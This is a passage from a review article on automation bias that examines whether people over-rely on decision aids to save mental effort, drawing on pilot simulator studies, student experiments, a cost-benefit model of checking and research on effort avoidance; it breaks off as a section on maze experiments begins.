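# Effort-saving and dual-process explanations of automation bias

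## What automation bias is and what the effort explanation claims

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of doing one's own search and analysis, so that the machine's errors become the user's. Researchers have studied it since the early 1990s, first among airline pilots and later among doctors, soldiers and students in laboratories. One group of explanations starts from the claim that thinking takes effort and that people avoid it when a machine gives them an answer.

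The best-known case is a simulated flight with an engine fire, which Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) reported in *Electronic Checklists*. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, while other cockpit indicators pointed to the burning one. According to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, 75% of the pilots followed the automated checklist, and 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

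Those percentages are probably based on very few people. In *Electronic checklists*, Degani and Palmer (1991) compared two kinds of electronic checklist with a paper one, using twelve aircrews from one airline. The wrong-engine result may well come from the same flights. If it does, and the crews were split evenly, four crews used each checklist, and the 75% and 25% figures represent three crews and one crew.

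Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, although they had been reminded during preparation that five other indicators of engine fire were available. Afterwards they said they would never shut down an engine in response to such a message and would only bring it back to idle. The magazine offers another possible explanation, unrelated to saving effort, that a pilot who has not followed events closely may doubt himself before he doubts the computer.

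A decision aid is a system that gives a cue, warning, recommendation or answer to a person who makes the final decision. Examples include the faulty checklist, software that recommends a reading of a mammogram, and a chatbot when someone acts on its reply. Automation bias is usually defined as errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb. This definition comes from *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues.

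An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a pilot might let the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alert sounds, even though the altimeter reading differs from the flight plan. A commission error is following an aid's wrong direction despite available information that contradicts it. The standard example is shutting down the healthy engine. Overreliance is a broader term that covers any acceptance of an aid's wrong output, even by a person who had no means of knowing better.

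The effort explanation borrows from older work on human thinking. The social psychologists Susan Fiske and Shelley Taylor described people as cognitive misers, who spend as little mental effort as a task allows. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word satisficing for stopping at the first option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Psychologists call fast, effortless thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2.

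These ideas explain slightly differently why a pilot might follow the checklist without reading the gauges. A miser skips the gauges because reading them takes effort. A satisficer stops looking because the checklist's answer meets his standard of "good enough". In System 1 terms, the checklist's answer feels right, so slower thinking never starts. Satisficing is the most charitable explanation, since the pilot's standard may be right for the stakes as he sees them. It also most clearly implies that higher stakes should change what he does.

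### When following the aid is sensible

Following an aid that is usually right is often the best thing a busy person can do. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on a series of experiments, gives figures that show why. Eighty students did a simplified flight task on a computer. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on the map, which happened 100 times over eight trials. Half of the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid gave no message for six events and recommended the wrong response to six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did.

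Students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.68 for students without it. A student who did only what the aid recommended would have scored 88, which is also higher than the unaided average. But relying on the aid led to errors on the twelve events where it failed. Aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, and almost a quarter of them followed all six.

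People using an aid cannot tell beforehand which of its recommendations are wrong, so they choose a policy more than they choose individual answers. Someone who follows a good aid will get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone, so one wrong acceptance is weak evidence against the policy. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) defines relying on an aid as rational when it maximises gains or minimises losses. Over-reliance is relying on an aid when ignoring it would have done better, and disuse is failing to rely on a superior aid.

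An error alone does not show that a user's acceptance of an aid's advice was biased. A researcher must at least show that information contradicting the aid was within the user's reach. Jovchevski and colleagues treat this as part of the concept. On their account, a pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction may be showing automation bias only if there were visible discrepancies on the instruments.

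One experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe is hard to classify. Participants saw photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each, about half of which contained a camouflaged soldier. A "contrast detector" then indicated whether a soldier was present, and participants took as long as they liked to make their own judgment. They erred on 27% of the slides when the detector was wrong and on 13% when it was right. This is overreliance in the wide sense, but participants couldn't use the extra time to check the photograph because it was already gone. Some of the 27% may also be slides they would have misjudged without any detector.

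That last worry applies generally, and only a comparison with unaided people can settle it. A quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist also shut down the wrong engine, so only the excess over 25% can be attributed to the automation. Skitka's unaided students provide the same comparison for omission errors, but not for commission errors, because they had no wrong recommendation to follow.

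Users may also defer to an aid because they overestimate its accuracy, not because they are reluctant to think. Students whom Dzindolet's team told to expect an imperfect automated detector still predicted that it would make only about 14 errors in 200 trials, compared with about 46 for a human helper. Someone who expects so few errors has a reason to defer to the machine, even if it is less accurate than they believe. This is less of a problem in Skitka's experiment, where students underestimated the aid's accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%, and all correctly recalled that the gauges were accurate. They still followed most of the aid's wrong recommendations.

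Jovchevski and colleagues add that an error made under an unreasonable workload may not count as automation bias. They apply this to reports that Israeli analysts approved targets from Lavender, a system that generates lists of people to strike, after looking at some of them for only a few seconds. They argue that, to the extent the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting killings are wrongful use of a system and not automation bias. This seems right about blame, but it is awkward for the effort explanation, which predicts some of the most errors under heavy load. Excluding overloaded users from the definition would also exclude some of the best evidence for the explanation, and no one has drawn a sharp line between a load that makes checking difficult and one that makes it impossible.

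Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak automation bias, in which the user never consults the contradicting evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the user attends to it and follows the aid regardless. Saved effort easily explains the weak form, but the strong form is harder to explain this way because the user has already made the effort to read the gauge. The two forms can't be distinguished from the wrong-engine percentages alone, because a crew that never looked at the indicators and a crew that looked and disbelieved them shut down the same engine.

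### The explanation as four predictions

According to the effort explanation, people check an automated aid's answers less than they should because checking takes time and mental effort. The aid's answer is on the screen before users have worked out their own, and adopting it takes almost no effort. Testing it means finding other information, reading it and deciding which source to believe. People limit this work, so some wrong answers get through. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on how likely the aid is to be wrong, how serious the error would be, and how much time and effort the check would take.

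The idea entered this field as one of three hypotheses that Mosier and Skitka put forward in 1996, and in a loose form it can fit almost any result. Four predictions make it testable:

1. People accept more wrong output when checking costs more.
2. They accept less wrong output when accuracy pays more.
3. People who enjoy thinking accept less of it than people who do not.
4. Acceptance of wrong output nearly vanishes when checking is almost free.

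Dzindolet and colleagues derive something close to the first two from theories of motivation. They argue that people rely more on the aid as other tasks, fatigue and boredom make doing a task themselves more burdensome. Rewards for success and penalties for failure counteract this. By the same reasoning, they suggest that among highly motivated people on the battlefield "misuse may not exist at all", and they mention interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned their automated systems off.

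As the soldiers' case shows, turning a system off removes its good advice along with its bad. A test of the payment prediction therefore has to count acceptance of right and wrong output separately. If higher stakes make people reject both equally, they have turned against the aid, which doesn't show whether they are checking it. The test also has to vary the stakes. In one study by Dzindolet's team, students could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials, and had to choose whether the reward would depend on their own decisions or the detector's. Even among those who had learned that the detector was far better, 81% chose their own. Everyone was offered the same reward, though, so the result doesn't show what effect a larger one would have.

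The prediction about people who enjoy thinking concerns need for cognition, a stable tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, which psychologists measure by questionnaire. Skitka gave 70 students a general personality inventory and a measure of a related trait, the need for a quick and definite answer. Only the closed-mindedness scale was related to siding with the computer, with more closed-minded students doing so somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.26). Because the study tested about ten scales, one correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

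Those 70 students took part in a study that nearly tests the prediction about checking that takes no effort. Skitka modelled it on the wrong-engine case. The students read that they were flying a two-engine aircraft and had heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges showed engine 1 normal and engine 2 failing. The students then made 18 choices between the engines, each with a stated reliability for the computer and for the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and with an airport either near or far. Skitka scored a choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges, so a person who favoured neither would average zero. The group averaged 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. In a second study, about a car whose computer and gauges disagreed over an overheating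 engine, 69 other students averaged −0.01.

Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors have mostly failed to look at the other information, as the effort explanation requires, rather than looking and discounting it. However, the zero is a group average, and in the aircraft study it combines two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and one about equally far towards the gauges. The scenarios also removed both the effort of looking and the effort of deciding which source to trust. A pilot who sees the screen and the gauge disagree still has to work out which to trust, but the scenarios gave the answer on the page as a percentage. Participants were also in no real danger.

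The prediction about effortless checking is the hardest test of the effort explanation, because almost any account of automation bias allows that people take more care when they have time or money at stake. The other proposed causes are the machine's perceived authority and a feeling that it shares the responsibility, both of which Dzindolet and colleagues discuss, and the drawing of attention to the aid and away from other information, which is central to Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. If authority is the cause, users should still accept a good deal of wrong advice when the gauge is easy to read, because that doesn't make the machine seem less authoritative. The effort explanation, by contrast, is not specific to machines, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to rely on a human adviser's answer in the same heuristic way.

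If people accept wrong advice even when the evidence is in plain view, defenders of the effort explanation can reply that looking took no effort but weighing the advice against the evidence did. This may well be true in a given case, but the reply is fair only if someone has measured the effort of weighing separately from the errors. Otherwise, every wrong answer a person accepts counts as evidence that checking it was too much work.

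## How the explanation arose in studies of pilots and cockpit automation

"Cognitive miser" comes from research on how people judge other people. Fiske and Taylor used the term in their textbook *Social Cognition* to sum up experiments in which people relied on stereotypes, first impressions and other short cuts. By the second edition, which Skitka cites, they preferred "motivated tactician", meaning someone who chooses between quick and careful thinking depending on their goal. The researchers who applied the idea to pilots kept the earlier term, which describes someone who saves effort out of habit. A motivated tactician should save much less effort when a mistake could bring down an aircraft.

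In a 1996 book chapter, Kathleen Mosier, who studied pilots' decisions at NASA's Ames Research Center, and social psychologist Linda Skitka proposed three reasons why people rely on decision aids when they shouldn't. One was the cognitive miser hypothesis. People may also treat the computer as an authority that knows better than they do, and they may feel less responsible for the result because the computer shares the job, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

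Psychologists already knew about deference to authority and diffusion of responsibility from studies of groups. Aviation Today gives the example that people clap and cheer less loudly in a group than alone. In an experiment that Skitka cites, people working in threes made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen. Mosier and Skitka extended this work by counting the computer as a member of the group. The miser hypothesis doesn't need that step, since a printed table of answers would be just as tempting to someone trying to save mental effort.

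The causes are hard to tell apart in practice, because a pilot who thinks watching the engines is the computer's job will put less effort into it, and so will a pilot who just wants to save effort.

### Pilots who felt accountable

Responsibility is probably the easiest of these causes to vary in an experiment, because experimenters can tell people they will have to answer for what they do. Research outside aviation had found that this reduces many errors of judgment. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) described two parallel experiments on automation bias, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it significantly more often and made significantly fewer errors than the others.

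The 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues, which seems to be the full report of the pilot experiment, is less encouraging. The pilots flew simulated flights in "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials, and had chances to make omission and commission errors. Holding the pilots accountable did not significantly affect their performance. The researchers found a difference only when they sorted the pilots afterwards by how accountable they said they felt.

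Grouping pilots by how accountable they said they felt gives much weaker evidence than an effect of imposed accountability would have. Pilots who feel responsible may be more careful anyway, and some may have said they felt accountable because they remembered checking. Imposed accountability might also have little effect on people whose job already makes them answer for their flying. Even a clear positive result would not have separated the possible causes, because accountability also gives people who save mental effort a reason to think harder.

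When the pilots described how they had decided, they also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. The false engine fire on the way to San Francisco, after which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine, probably belongs to this study. If it does, some pilots shut down an engine because of one message and later recalled other signs of fire. This fits the idea that they never looked for other signs and later remembered what usually accompanies a fire. Asking pilots whether they checked is therefore a poor way to find out. A pilot who sincerely reports that he saw confirming instruments may not have looked at them, or he may have misread them because the message led him to expect a fire.

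### Students with and without an aid

Skitka's flight experiment with 80 students linked omission errors to the monitoring aid, since students who flew without the aid missed almost none of the events that it failed to announce to the others. Checking the gauges took very little effort. The aid's messages appeared in the top left quarter of a 14-inch screen, directly above the gauges, and a gauge that went into the red stayed there for ten seconds unless the student pressed a button. The joystick task competed most for the students' attention, and it ran continuously through eight trials of a little over eight minutes each.

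Skitka's report misstates one of these results in its summary. It says that students responded to the six unannounced events with 97% accuracy without the aid and 65% with it. The 97% is right, but students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41%, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% is almost certainly the share of the aid's wrong recommendations that they followed, 3.92 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the same experiment in a 1999 journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, and the figures that Aviation Today took from it support this correction. Students missed 41% of the events with the aid and 3% without it, and they made the commission error 65% of the time.

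In the abstract of the journal article, Skitka and colleagues write that people without the automation out-performed people with it. This is true of the events on which the aid failed, but aided students did better over the whole task. The figures in the NASA report show where their lead of five events came from:

| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
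| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong recommendation | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

Skitka doesn't give the 6.00 for unaided students. I calculated it by subtracting their scores on the other events from their total, allowing for rounding. They apparently got full marks on these six events because nobody gave them a wrong recommendation and the right response was often to do nothing, so the comparison is not a fair measure of their vigilance. On the 88 ordinary events, when the aid worked, students scored 94% with it and 82% without it.

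#### Two awkward results

Aided and unaided students rated the experiment equally difficult and reported equal effort, although aided students would be expected to report less effort if people rely on an aid to save it. Aided students were also no better at tracking the target, as they should have been if they had shifted their spare attention to the joystick.

The effort questions were not well suited to this purpose. They asked students whether they had tried to improve their tracking on every trial, and whether they had tried to respond faster to the gauges and the map. A student who tried to respond fast by obeying the aid instantly would report high effort and little checking. Each student also did the task in only one condition, so they had nothing to compare it with. Still, if people rely on an aid to save effort, there should be some sign of saved effort, and Skitka found none in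 this study.

The other awkward result is that aided students followed most of the wrong recommendations even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy. A rough calculation from Skitka's figures suggests that, if the aid had been as inaccurate as they thought, relying on it that heavily would have left them worse off than having no aid. Compared with an unaided student, an aided one did better by about 0.13 of an event each time the aid worked and worse by about 0.52 each time it failed. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, their advantage would have disappeared once it failed on about a fifth of events. They estimated that it missed about 19% of events and misdirected them on about 18% of the rest, which amounts to failing on about a third.

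A cognitive miser would behave this way if checking the gauge seemed like more trouble than avoiding a wrong button press was worth. It may well have seemed that way to the students, who were working for course credit. However, they gave their estimates after the task and may have had no definite figure in mind while flying.

#### Who followed the wrong recommendations

The differences among the aided students support an explanation based on responsibility at least as much as one based on effort. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed that it made them more accurate (0.59). Students' self-reported effort was not significantly related to their errors. But "off-loading responsibility for gauge events" nearly describes not watching the gauges, so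 the 0.66 correlation may partly come from measuring the same thing twice.

Students who thought the aid often gave wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). One sentence in Skitka's summary mistakenly reverses this result, attributing the fewest errors to students who thought the aid most reliable. The authority hypothesis predicts the negative correlation, but people sensibly saving effort would also produce it, because checking is more worthwhile when the aid is more likely to be wrong.

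Students who found the task easy also made more commission errors. This seems to contradict the prediction that a heavier load leads to more reliance, but the task may have seemed easy because these students followed the aid, in which case the result supports the effort explanation. A correlation between two things that people report afterward can't show which came first.

### Another crew member, an order to check, and a warning

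Real cockpits usually hold two people, who could catch each other's mistakes. Skitka had 48 students do the flight task alone and 96 do it in pairs, with a pilot at the joystick and buttons and a co-pilot helping to monitor. The co-pilot also worked on 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong recommendations.

Skitka also varied what the students learned beforehand. Some heard that they could check the aid's recommendations against the gauges and the map, and others heard that they must. Another group heard that they must check and also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every recommendation.

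Students told that they could check followed 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations on average, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. Those told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about the bias followed 2.59. Adding a co-pilot or the word "Verify" made no difference. None of these measures changed omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later reported the same pattern in *The International Journal of Aviation Psychology*: training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and teams did no better than people working alone.

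The order to check failed, which counts against using instructions to fix automation bias. It counts less against the effort explanation, because an order doesn't make checking easier or make the aid seem less reliable. A lesson about the bias might have made errors seem more likely, and checking more worthwhile, but it might equally have told the students what the experimenters were counting. Even the students who had the lesson accepted 43% of the wrong recommendations, although the gauges were on the same screen.

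The difference between the two kinds of error also makes sense in terms of effort, although Skitka doesn't explain it this way. A user who gets a wrong recommendation knows when to check and what to check. When the aid gives no alert, the user knows neither, so a student who wants to catch unannounced events has to keep watching four gauges and a map for an hour, which takes much more effort than glancing at them six times, or even a hundred, to check recommendations.

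Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They focus on omission errors with alerting systems, including one from health care. They argue that the term misrepresents the causes of these errors and leads people to favour training and new procedures that leave some of those causes unaddressed. The unchanged omission errors in the crew study illustrate this concern. Their objection also applies to "miser", which suggests that the user could easily have done better by putting in more effort.

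### Failing to look, or looking and discounting

Skitka calls failing to look at the gauge a "short-circuited analysis" and giving it too little weight "discounting". Her simulator did not record where people looked, so it could not show which of the two had happened.

She therefore wrote scenarios in which participants could not miss the gauge readings. In the engine scenario, the computer and the gauges indicated that different engines were failing, and the text stated both readings and how reliable each source was. In the car scenario, a computer in a new luxury car reported that the engine was overheating while the gauges were normal, or the other way round. In the nuclear scenario, 61 students played a shift supervisor at a power plant where the computer and gauges gave conflicting readings about whether the reactor core was overheating. An emergency shutdown would cut off power to thousands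 of homes for hours. In some versions, failing to shut down an overheating reactor would release radioactivity.

Participants showed no overall preference for the computer in the nuclear scenario, as in the other two. Their mean score was 0.04 on the scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer). People who discount gauges that contradict a computer should have favoured the computer, so Skitka concluded that commission errors, like omission errors, come from failing to watch the gauges.

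She had a practical reason to welcome this conclusion, because she thought it would be very difficult to help people who discounted evidence they had seen, whereas designers can make a neglected gauge easier to notice. But weighing evidence fairly on paper doesn't show that the students in the simulator had failed to look at their gauges. Later experiments on how people cross-check aids found that some commission errors occurred when people hadn't looked at the contrary evidence and others when they had, including cases where they looked at it without taking it in.

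#### A preference for doing something

The scenarios suggested that commission errors could also come from a preference for action over inaction when in doubt, which has nothing to do with computers or effort. In the simulator, the aid's wrong recommendations were always to act, while the gauges usually implied doing nothing. A student with this preference would follow the aid and seem biased towards automation.

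The car and nuclear scenarios tested this by varying which source indicated that action was needed. When the computer recommended shutting down the reactor, the mean was +0.36, meaning people sided with the computer in about 68% of choices. When the gauges indicated a need to shut down and the computer reported no problem, the mean was −0.38, so people sided with the gauges about as often. People tended to shut the reactor down either way, especially if it could release radioactivity. Drivers in a safe neighbourhood also tended to stop the car whichever source had reported the fault, but drivers in a dangerous one did not.

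So some of the 65% in the simulator may reflect a readiness to press buttons. How much is unknown, because Skitka suggested repeating the test in a simulator but does not report doing so. The false engine fire has the same weakness, since the message called for a shutdown and the other instruments gave no reason to act. The original wrong-engine case does not have this problem, because the checklist and the indicators both called for shutting down an engine and differed over which one. The engine scenario copied that feature, so it gives the clearest evidence of the three.

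The personality questionnaires added little. The link with closed-mindedness in the engine scenario did not reappear in the other two. In the car scenario, students who disliked ambiguity sided with the computer more often, and in the nuclear scenario, students who liked order did. The correlations were about the same size. All three traits are parts of the same questionnaire, so they may reflect a weak common tendency, but Skitka concluded that no individual difference had replicated.

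### The three causes in one framework

In a 2001 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Dzindolet and colleagues turned Mosier and Skitka's three hypotheses into a single framework with cognitive, social and motivational parts. The framework covers disuse of automation as well as over-reliance on it.

The cognitive part of the framework comes from the miser hypothesis. Its only input is whether the aid gives its answer before the person has decided. If it does, people tend to use the answer in place of their own search, either by adopting it outright or by giving it too much weight. Dzindolet's team cite a study of flight planning in which many pilots who saw a computer's poor route explored fewer alternatives than pilots who had not seen it. They add that this part of the framework cannot explain why people ignore good aids, because it describes only a tendency to rely on aids.

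In this version of the authority hypothesis, people rely on an aid if they think it is more reliable than they are, but they can misjudge either one's reliability. They tend to overrate their own ability, and they expect automation to be nearly perfect before they have used it. This would explain why people don't always rely more on a more reliable aid, since improving it makes no difference until its reliability exceeds their estimate of their own.

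Dzindolet's team based the motivational part of its explanation on a theory of why people slack in groups. The theory holds that people work hard if they think their effort is needed, that the group's success will bring a good outcome, and that the outcome is worth the effort. Switching between manual and automatic control makes the work more burdensome, as do other tasks, fatigue and boredom. An aid that seems better than its user makes the user's effort seem unnecessary, so believing that an aid is reliable can reduce effort as well as increase trust.

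The reluctance to make an effort, which is why people are called misers, has therefore moved from the cognitive part of the explanation to the motivational part, which grew from diffusion of responsibility. In the cognitive part, people rely on the aid because its answer arrives early, so money or spare time should make no difference. In the motivational part, they rely on it because the work takes more effort than it is worth, so both should matter. An experiment that finds no effect of payment would count against the motivational account but not the cognitive one.

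In the soldier-detection experiments by Dzindolet's team, most people used the aid too little when they saw its answer only after recording their own. The team took this as indirect evidence that seeing the aid's answer first produces over-reliance. They say they don't know how much weight each part of their framework carries, or how large a reward would have to be to turn over-reliance into disuse. Without those weights, the framework can explain either a rise or a fall in reliance in most situations. It makes firm predictions only when an experiment holds two of the three parts constant and varies the third.

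Mosier later adopted the terms System 1 and System 2. In *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012) use them to describe how pilots would make decisions in the more automated air traffic system that the United States was planning. They regard neither system as good or bad in itself. Fast recognition serves an expert pilot well when he looks out of the window at clouds, but it can fail him when he reads layers of computed data on a screen, which they think require slow analysis. They also expect displays of numbers and text to encourage analysis, and graphics to encourage intuition.

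On this account, pilots can make errors even when they are willing to think. They may recognise a familiar pattern on the display and not analyse it further, and pilots with more experience know more patterns.

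## Checking or accepting as a trade of effort against accuracy

Writing down what a person gains and loses by checking shows which quantities should matter in the effort-saving explanation.

Suppose a decision aid has put an answer on the screen, and the user can either accept it or check it against other information. Five quantities decide which is better:

- *e*, the chance that the aid is wrong
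- *d*, the chance that a check corrects the error when the aid is wrong
- *f*, the chance that a check makes the user overturn the answer when the aid is right
- *L*, the loss from ending up with a wrong answer
- *c*, the cost of checking, in the same units as *L*

Accepting costs e·L on average. Someone who checks pays c every time and can still end up wrong in two ways. The aid may be wrong and the check may miss it, which has probability e·(1 − d), or the aid may be right and the user may overturn it, which has probability (1 − e)·f. Checking therefore costs c + [e·(1 − d) + (1 − e)·f]·L on average, and it is the cheaper policy when

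(e·d − (1 − e)·f)·L > c

Suppose an aid is wrong 6% of the time, about the rate at which Skitka's flight aid gave wrong recommendations. Suppose also that each mistake costs $1, and that a check catches 80% of the errors and never turns a right answer into a wrong one. A check is then worth 0.06 × 0.8 × $1, or 4.8 cents, so a user should skip it if it costs 5 cents. Over 100 answers, a user who accepts everything loses $6. A user who checks everything spends $5 on checking and loses $1.20 to missed errors, for a total of $6.20.

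With d kept at 0.8, changing the other quantities gives these values:

| e | f | L | Value of a check | Worth 5 cents? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.06 | 0 | $1 | 4.8 cents | no |
| 0.01 | 0 | $1 | 0.8 cents | no |
| 0.20 | 0 | $1 | 16 cents | yes |
| 0.06 | 0 | $2 | 9.6 cents | yes |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | $1 | 2.9 cents | no |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | $1 | −0.8 cents | no |
| 0.06 | 0.06 | $100 | −84 cents | no |

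Experiments usually measure overreliance as the share of the aid's wrong answers that people accept, but because of the effect of e, a high share may just mean that the aid rarely errs. When checking costs 5 cents, sensible users accept every wrong answer from the aid that errs 1% of the time and only a fifth of the wrong answers from the aid that errs 20% of the time. Yet they make one mistake per 100 answers with the first aid and four with the second.

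Because most answers are right, even a small f spoils many of them. At e = 0.06 and d = 0.8, a check that spoils just over 5% of the right answers has no net benefit, even if it takes no effort. Above that rate, raising the stakes makes checking a worse choice, as in the $100 row. The prediction that people accept less wrong output when accuracy pays more therefore applies only to people whose checks do more good than harm.

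For this reason, d and f need to be measured separately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed experiments on AI advice and left out several that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or how often people switched their answers.

Users act on the e they believe in. Skitka's students estimated it at 18%, which would make a check worth 14.4 cents instead of 4.8. If the effort and value of a check were fixed, a user should check every answer or none. Most of the students checked some answers but not others, so either the effort of checking varied from moment to moment or they were not weighing effort against accuracy. They followed 65% of the wrong recommendations, which implies that they checked about 44% of them, not 35%, if a check catches 80% of errors.

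### Good enough, and easy enough

Few people could supply these five numbers, and working them out would itself take effort. Satisficing avoids this problem because the user needs only a standard. A user satisfied with 90% accuracy will accept the answers of an aid that errs 6% of the time, whether a check costs 5 cents or half a cent. Under the formula, however, the half-cent check is worthwhile. So if people start checking as soon as it becomes easier, they are weighing the effort of checking, or at least adjusting their standard to it. Simon thought people raise their standards when good options are easy to find, which makes the two ideas harder to separate in practice.

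John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson describe an "adaptive decision maker" who has a stock of strategies for choosing among options, some thorough and some quick, and picks one by weighing its effort against its accuracy on the task at hand. They estimated each strategy's effort by breaking it into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two values, and counting them, which can be done before anyone chooses a strategy.

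Peter Todd and Izak Benbasat applied this idea to computer aids. At the time, designers assumed that people with more processing power would use it to analyse problems in more depth. For his 1988 dissertation, *An experimental investigation of the impact of computer based decision aids*, Todd asked people to think aloud while choosing among five, ten or twenty options, with or without an aid. Those with the aid did not process significantly more information. With ten or twenty options, almost all the aided participants used elimination by aspects, which means dropping every option that fails on one attribute, then repeating this with the next attribute. The unaided participants set minimum standards and looked for options that met all of them. Todd interpreted both patterns as attempts to keep effort low.

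He then changed the aid to give more support to a thorough strategy, in which the user compares options attribute by attribute and adds up the differences, and less to elimination. There was some evidence that people would use the thorough strategy once it was easy enough. Todd and Benbasat (1991), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Impact of Computer Based Decision Aids*, and Todd and Benbasat (1992), in *The Use of Information in Decision-Making*, seem to report the same experiments, so they add little independent support. The 1992 article concludes that an aid may save effort without improving decisions.

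These aids did not recommend an answer, so nobody in the experiments could follow a wrong one. The finding that aided people used no more information is also a null result, and think-aloud studies tend to be small. The experiments are still relevant to automation bias because people changed how they decided when the aid made one way of deciding easier. A later article, *The joint effects of effort and quality on decision strategy choice* (2000), objects that saving effort is not enough to change people's strategy, and that the quality of the decisions each strategy produces must also be considered. The formula likewise takes both into account, so a check that takes no effort still isn't worth making if it catches no errors.

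### Whether thinking is a cost at all

All of this assumes that people dislike mental effort in itself, not only because it takes time or leads to mistakes. Psychologists and economists had long taken this for granted, but Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) pointed out in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* that nobody seemed to have tested it directly.

In their first experiment, 43 people drew cards from two decks on a screen, 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, they said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour matched that of the previous card 90% of the time in one deck and 10% in the other, so people who chose the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about the difference. They chose the easier deck on 68% of draws, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often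 than the other.

The experimenters had ruled out the obvious alternative explanations. Participants believed they would be working for an hour whatever they chose, so they weren't choosing the easy deck to finish sooner. The 14 people who made errors at a higher rate on the easy deck still chose it 80% of the time, so avoiding mistakes is unlikely to explain their preference. Twelve people said they never noticed any difference between the decks, and they chose the easy one 71% of the time.

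The result held for other kinds of mental work. In sessions of fixed length, 16 people choosing between subtraction problems with and without carrying picked the easier kind 73% of the time. Much larger samples give similar figures. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, 811 participants chose the less demanding option on 65% of trials.

So c is greater than zero, but these experiments don't show how large it is. Participants lost nothing by choosing the easy deck, but they still chose the other one on about a third of draws. Switching between two questions about a number is also quite different from comparing a computer's answer with a gauge. da Silva Castanheira and Otto (2026), in *Demand avoidance in value-based choice under risk*, note that researchers have studied avoidance of mental effort much less in decisions where people weigh the value of options.

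### Unable or unwilling

A person may fail to check because they have no attention left for it or because they would rather not. Lack of attention lowers d, since an exhausted or overloaded user who tries to check will catch few errors, while reluctance raises c. As the stakes rise, a user with a d of 0.8 and a check that costs 20 cents, as in the worked example, should start checking once a mistake costs more than about $4.17, but if d is zero, checking is not worthwhile however much a mistake costs.

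If a shortage of capacity caused the preference for easy tasks, people with more capacity should show that preference less. In the sample of 811, people with higher IQ scores avoided effort slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). This favours unwillingness as the explanation, although the correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation in effort avoidance.

Other evidence, however, suggests that some of what looks like laziness may be people avoiding tasks they do badly, which in the formula is a low d or a high f. In the subtraction experiment by Kool and colleagues, people who took longer over the carrying problems tended to avoid them more (a correlation of 0.70). They warn that the causation could be reversed, because people who chose more of the hard problems got more practice. *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*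 describes experiments that took account of each person's skill. In the first two, with a visual task and then a motor task, participants were mostly indifferent between the two levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one. The levels were close together, which may fully explain this result.

None of these people had more work than they could handle, so the results describe how willing people are to check when they have capacity to spare. They don't show that a pilot with three alarms sounding could have checked if he had wanted to.

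### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, came closest to testing the formula with an AI that is sometimes wrong. They asked why showing people an AI's explanation usually fails to reduce overreliance, and answered that in most experiments reading the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task.

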